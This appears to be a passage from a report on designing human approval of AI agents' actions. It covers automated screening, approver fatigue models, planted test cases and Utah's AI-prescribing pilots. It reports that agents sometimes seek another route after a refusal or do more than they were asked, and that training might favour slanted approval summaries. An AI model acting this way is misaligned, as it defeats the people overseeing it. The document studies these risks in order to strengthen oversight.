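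Responsibility is a weaker part of the defence if the officer can't influence the outcome, because Anna can then blame the officer named on the file but can't get help from them. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where a law treats an overseer's presence as evidence that a system is safe, and much weaker against a right to have a competent person reconsider a decision.

### The November 2026 statements on human control

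Britain, the United States and China all endorsed human control of AI in November 2026. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always remain in control. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

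These statements leave open whether a person must approve an AI system's actions in advance or need only be able to stop them. They also don't specify which actions require a human decision, what the person must know, or how another country could verify that the control is real. Someone who studies one target for an hour and someone who confirms a list of fifty in a minute could both count as "involved" in a military decision.

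## How should required approval of AI actions be designed?

Organisations should let software screen most of what their AI agents do, and keep human approval for the few actions that could cause serious, irreversible harm. They should also plant faulty requests to check whether approvers catch them. Researchers have tested some parts of this approach with AI agents. Other parts come only from settings such as airports and hospitals, and nobody has tested the whole design.

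### How agents differ from the older cases

The most obvious difference between approving AI actions and other sign-offs is the number of requests. Utah's judges reviewed an average of 281 warrant applications each in almost three years, and one developer's agents can ask for that many approvals in a day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) worry about oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". A surgeon can ask a patient to explain an operation in her own words, but nobody could explain every command an agent runs.

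An agent also writes the case for its own approval. So does a police officer who applies for a warrant, but the officer swears an oath and can go to prison for lying. Developers may unintentionally train agents to write requests that people approve too easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If developers count approvals as successes, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that leave out the difficult parts. The paper presents this as a potential problem and doesn't measure it.

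Refusing an agent's request may not stop the action, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents try to find another way after a refusal. By contrast, an exporter who got round a refused licence would risk prosecution. Several participants in the study also described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the folder they were allowed to use.

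Copies of the same agent can also make the same mistake in hundreds of cases, whereas a surgeon who misreads a scan usually harms one patient. This makes sampling more useful for checking agents than for checking people. If an agent mishandles 5% of 500 cases, a random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one mistake. A reviewer who recognises the mistake can then correct every copy. Sampling does little to prevent a single disastrous action, though.

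The last difference makes agents easier to oversee, because software can log every action, screen it in advance and often reverse it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes a test of YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent undo its own changes. Across 102 dangerous runs, harm occurred in three of the 66 in which the agent undid something and in 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. The undo function may not explain the whole gap, because the mistakes the agent noticed may also have been easier to repair. No file system can unsend an email or recall a leaked password, and an organisation has little power to reverse what its agents do to somebody else's systems.

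### Approve everything, screen automatically, or redesign the job?

The argument for having a person approve every action is that only the user knows what they meant to allow, such as whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, people asked to approve each action blocked more of the unauthorised ones than people who first set rules.

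Some automated approvers are also very poor. *Shall We Approve?* reports that the approver TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of a set of test tasks, but blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous ones. Its false-block rate on the matching harmless tasks was also 8.8%, so it wasn't distinguishing dangerous tasks from harmless ones.

Requiring approval of every action is most realistic for agents that take few steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person can examine ten steps properly, but requiring approval of every action is much harder to defend for an agent that takes hundreds.

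Supporters of automated screening can point to Anthropic's experiment, in which screening caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Its catch rate also stayed the same throughout long sessions. A company can also improve a screening program for every user at once, which would be easier than retraining a million developers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the screening with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

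Under this approach, people still decide when the stakes are high, as Anthropic advises. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, gives similar advice and says that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping.

AWS and Anthropic disagree about how to decide which actions need a person's approval. AWS wants the final decision to rest on fixed rules, because text that an agent reads could mislead a language model into rating a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic relies mainly on a language model. Fixed rules are easier to audit, but they can't determine whether the user wanted a particular file deleted. An organisation could use fixed rules to always send certain actions to a person, and a language model to screen the rest. Ji and colleagues found that Anthropic's screening missed most of the unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous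 tasks, which is a reason to keep the rules.

Mitchell and colleagues think both approaches neglect the approver. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is when it fails. They argue that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to give the needs of the people supervising agents as much weight as the agents' capabilities.

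Keeping approval meaningful would require changes to both the software and the approver's job. The AI agent might finish a related set of changes and present them together, or ask the approver what assumption her approval rests on. Her employer would schedule breaks, rotate her between tasks and have her regularly do the underlying work without AI. The employer would also plant known errors in the agent's output and make sure she didn't benefit from approving it.

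Mitchell and colleagues argue that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is their reply to critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because different users want conflicting things.

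Some of their proposals are better supported than others. The evidence that AI use erodes skills is still early, and a finding about brain activity in people writing essays is a weak basis for judging whether a programmer can spot a bad command. One of their suggestions, recording an opinion before seeing the AI's, didn't help physicians in the heart-sound trial. But they are probably right that the choice of agent matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

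The three positions overlap more than their supporters suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to do some things without asking, because they consider expert attention scarce. Their case for training gets stronger as automated screening improves, because a person who sees only the rare hard cases has few chances to practise.

### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the scarcity of attention into a model. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The reviewer's reliability *r* is her chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on her load *ℓ*, the number of actions that have already come to her:

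*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she tires. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action at first, but only half of them at a load of 50 and one in five at loads of 65 or more.

A dangerous action can get through because the program didn't send it to the reviewer or because she was too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold for review means fewer dangerous actions bypass her, but she overlooks more of them because she has more to review. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, to find the share that a person should review.

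| Capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything lets more danger through than reviewing about two-thirds.

No real people took part. Turan labelled the actions alone and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. Language models played the three reviewers who labelled the same actions to test how far people agree about risk. They agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Turan's model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

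The result depends on which requests the reviewer sees as well as on her fatigue. Suppose 100 requests arrive, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. By Turan's equation, she stops 5.6 of the 10 dangerous requests if she reviews everything. If a program approves half the requests at random, she is less tired but sees only five dangerous ones and stops 4.4. If the program instead approves 50 harmless requests, she sees all 10 dangerous ones and stops 8.7. To improve on full review, the program has to leave at least seven of the 10 dangerous requests among the 50 she reviews.

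Asking people less often therefore helps only if the program is good at choosing which questions to skip. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from another simulation. Yan's results with real participants are consistent with this, since those who answered 10 prompts were no more careful than those who answered 18.

Turan's other calculation, which ignores fatigue, reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats letting through an action that should never run as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an action is above 2%. The program's estimates for the hard cases were so uncertain that the best policy under this weighting was to ask about nearly everything. Before choosing a threshold, a company that uses a model like this should therefore measure how well its program sorts actions and how quickly its reviewers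 tire.

### An example with 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, four of them dangerous. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each action would need 16.7 hours, or just over two working days. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, she would stop about 0.5 dangerous actions per day's worth of actions, while automated screening with an 89% catch rate would stop about 3.6.

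These rates come from one experiment by a company that sells the screening, and they may not transfer to other agents, approvers or dangers. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. At that rate, a person who answered 2,000 prompts a day would stop about 0.2 dangerous commands. The screening could do much worse, stopping about 0.8 a day if it missed 81% of dangerous actions, as it did in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. It would also wrongly block about eight harmless actions a day at the 0.4% rate Anthropic found in an earlier test.

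Now suppose that 20 of the 2,000 actions are irreversible, and the company sends those to a named approver for ten minutes each. That takes 3.3 hours a day. What she adds depends on how many dangerous actions reach her and how many of those she catches:

hours of review per harm prevented = *h* / (*m* × *c*)

where *h* is her hours a day, *m* is the number of dangerous actions a day that the screening misses and she sees, and *c* is her catch rate. If two of the four dangerous actions are irreversible, the screening misses 11% of them, so *m* is 0.22. With a catch rate of 60%, she would prevent one irreversible harm about every eight days, at a cost of about 25 hours. Most companies would accept that to save a customer database, though not to save a draft report.

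But Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the screening let through. At that rate, she would spend nearly 300 hours over three months to prevent one harm. The case for a human approver therefore depends heavily on whether ten minutes with good information would let her catch a far larger share than the testers did, and nobody has measured that.

### A design, and where each part comes from

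| Part of the design | Tested with AI or borrowed? |
|---|---|
| Software screens routine actions | Tested with AI |
| A person approves serious, irreversible actions | Borrowed from hospitals' double-checks of high-risk drugs |
| Standing permissions are narrow | Tested with AI, on 16 people |
| The approver sees effects in plain language | Partly tested with AI |
| Some of her information comes from outside the agent | Borrowed from warrants and double-checking |
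| She states what will change before she approves | Borrowed from medical consent |
| She gains nothing by approving and can refuse safely | Borrowed from export rules |
| Planted test cases measure her catch rate | Tested with AI as a measurement, borrowed from airports as a way to improve detection |
| Preset results end or restore the sign-off | In use with AI in Utah, results not yet known |

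**Which actions need approval.** An action should need a person's approval if it could do serious harm and the organisation couldn't reverse it. Payments, messages to outsiders and the deletion of data without a backup are likely examples. The agent has to ask first, because asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). AWS recommends blocking the action if nobody answers in time.

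The organisation should also limit how many requests one approver receives in a day. When requests exceed that limit, the agents should wait or the organisation should add another approver, because otherwise the first one will have to skim. An organisation that can do neither is running more agents than it can supervise.

Some routine actions can have standing permission. In a test in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With an ordinary prompt, that choice gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. With the paper's new design, the permission applied only within a specific boundary, so a careless click gave the agent less access. AWS adds that the organisation should be able to revoke these permissions, and that the riskiest actions shouldn't qualify for them.

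An approval prompt should say what a command will do, such as "deletes 4,120 customer records; last backup nine days ago". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also showing whether the user could recover from the action. Participants in Yan's study did fairly well with plain descriptions, but the study didn't compare them with raw commands. The approver also needs to see earlier steps, since reading a password, writing a file and publishing it may each look harmless but could together leak the password. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display organized around the combined consequences of such steps.

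A separate program should work out and describe the proposed action's effects, so that the approver doesn't depend on the agent's account. AWS would also show her the agent's reasoning, which could help her understand the request but could also persuade her too easily. Showing the reasoning below the program's description is a reasonable compromise, but somebody should test it.

Before approving an AI action, the approver could type what it will change and how the organisation would recover, much as a patient explains an operation when a doctor asks. The prompt shouldn't contain the answer word for word, or the approver could copy it.

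The developer who started the agent knows what she wanted, so she can confirm the aim. But she also wants to finish, so a colleague with no stake in the project should decide whether the agent may take an irreversible step. That colleague needs enough skill to judge the step and shouldn't have a target for the number of requests cleared. The form should make refusing as easy as approving, which Utah's warrant system does not. After a refusal, the agent should stop pursuing that goal until a person gives it new instructions.

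Planted test cases can measure the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the approver stops. Planting them is safer here than in most of the older cases, because the software can discard a planted command whatever the approver clicks. One planted case each working day would give 100 results in about five months, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. In the 2,000-action example, it would also raise the share of dangerous requests among those the approver sees from about 1% to about 6%, which should help her notice real ones if the airport and laboratory results carry over.

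The cases planted to test approvers should vary, because searchers improve mostly at finding the kinds of cases planted before. The organisation should also count the sound requests that approvers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed case to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it to judge performance. Approvers should therefore know about the planted cases and what happens to the results.

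The organisation should decide in advance when to withdraw or restore a sign-off. It could withdraw one if the hours of review per harm prevented stay too high even after it has improved the approver's information and reduced her load. It should restore approval after a serious incident. It should also restore approval for a time when the agent is updated to a new version or gains access to a new tool, because its earlier good record may not carry over.

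### Utah's staged withdrawal of physician approval

Utah is testing whether physician review of a medical AI's prescriptions can be reduced in stages. In a pilot that runs until October 2027, an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels from a fixed list. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they go out. Physicians then check only a weekly sample.

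The state's own account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some ways and looser in others. It says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, later reviews are weekly, and the final stage requires a monthly check of at least 10%. Before the AI can advance, physicians must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed any "hard stop", a case that it has to block or hand to a person. A severe adverse event brings back physician approval for every prescription.

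Automatic restoration is worth copying elsewhere. So is a change Utah made to an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) ended advance review after the first 250 patients. Now advance review ends separately for each group of medicines, once that group reaches 250 prescriptions. This is safer because an AI can be reliable with one drug and repeatedly make the same mistake with another.

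Small early stages can still miss rare errors. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of affecting none of the first 100 patients, and a 55% chance of affecting none of the first 600. Once physicians check only 10% of prescriptions, they will see about one in ten of those mistakes, and only after the patient has the medicine. This risk is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart drugs.

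Doctors have objected to how the state supervises these pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. An update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months, and that the office didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits.

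A physician's review makes a pilot safe only if the physician catches the AI's mistakes. The 95% rule for Nolla can't show whether that happens, because it measures only how often physicians approve what the AI prescribes. Suppose 10% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong. If physicians examine the prescriptions and catch 80% of the mistakes, they will agree with the AI 92% of the time, and the AI will fail the test. If they sign everything, they will agree 100% of the time, and it will pass. Careless approval in the first stage would therefore help remove physicians from the second.

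Utah plans to have outside auditors examine the decision logs and stress-test the AI, which may expose some of its mistakes. To test the physicians, the state could add fictional patients to their queue, such as a pregnant woman for whom the AI appears to have prescribed an unsuitable drug. The software would never send those prescriptions to a pharmacy. The AI would then advance only if physicians who had shown they could catch bad prescriptions rarely found any in real patients' cases.
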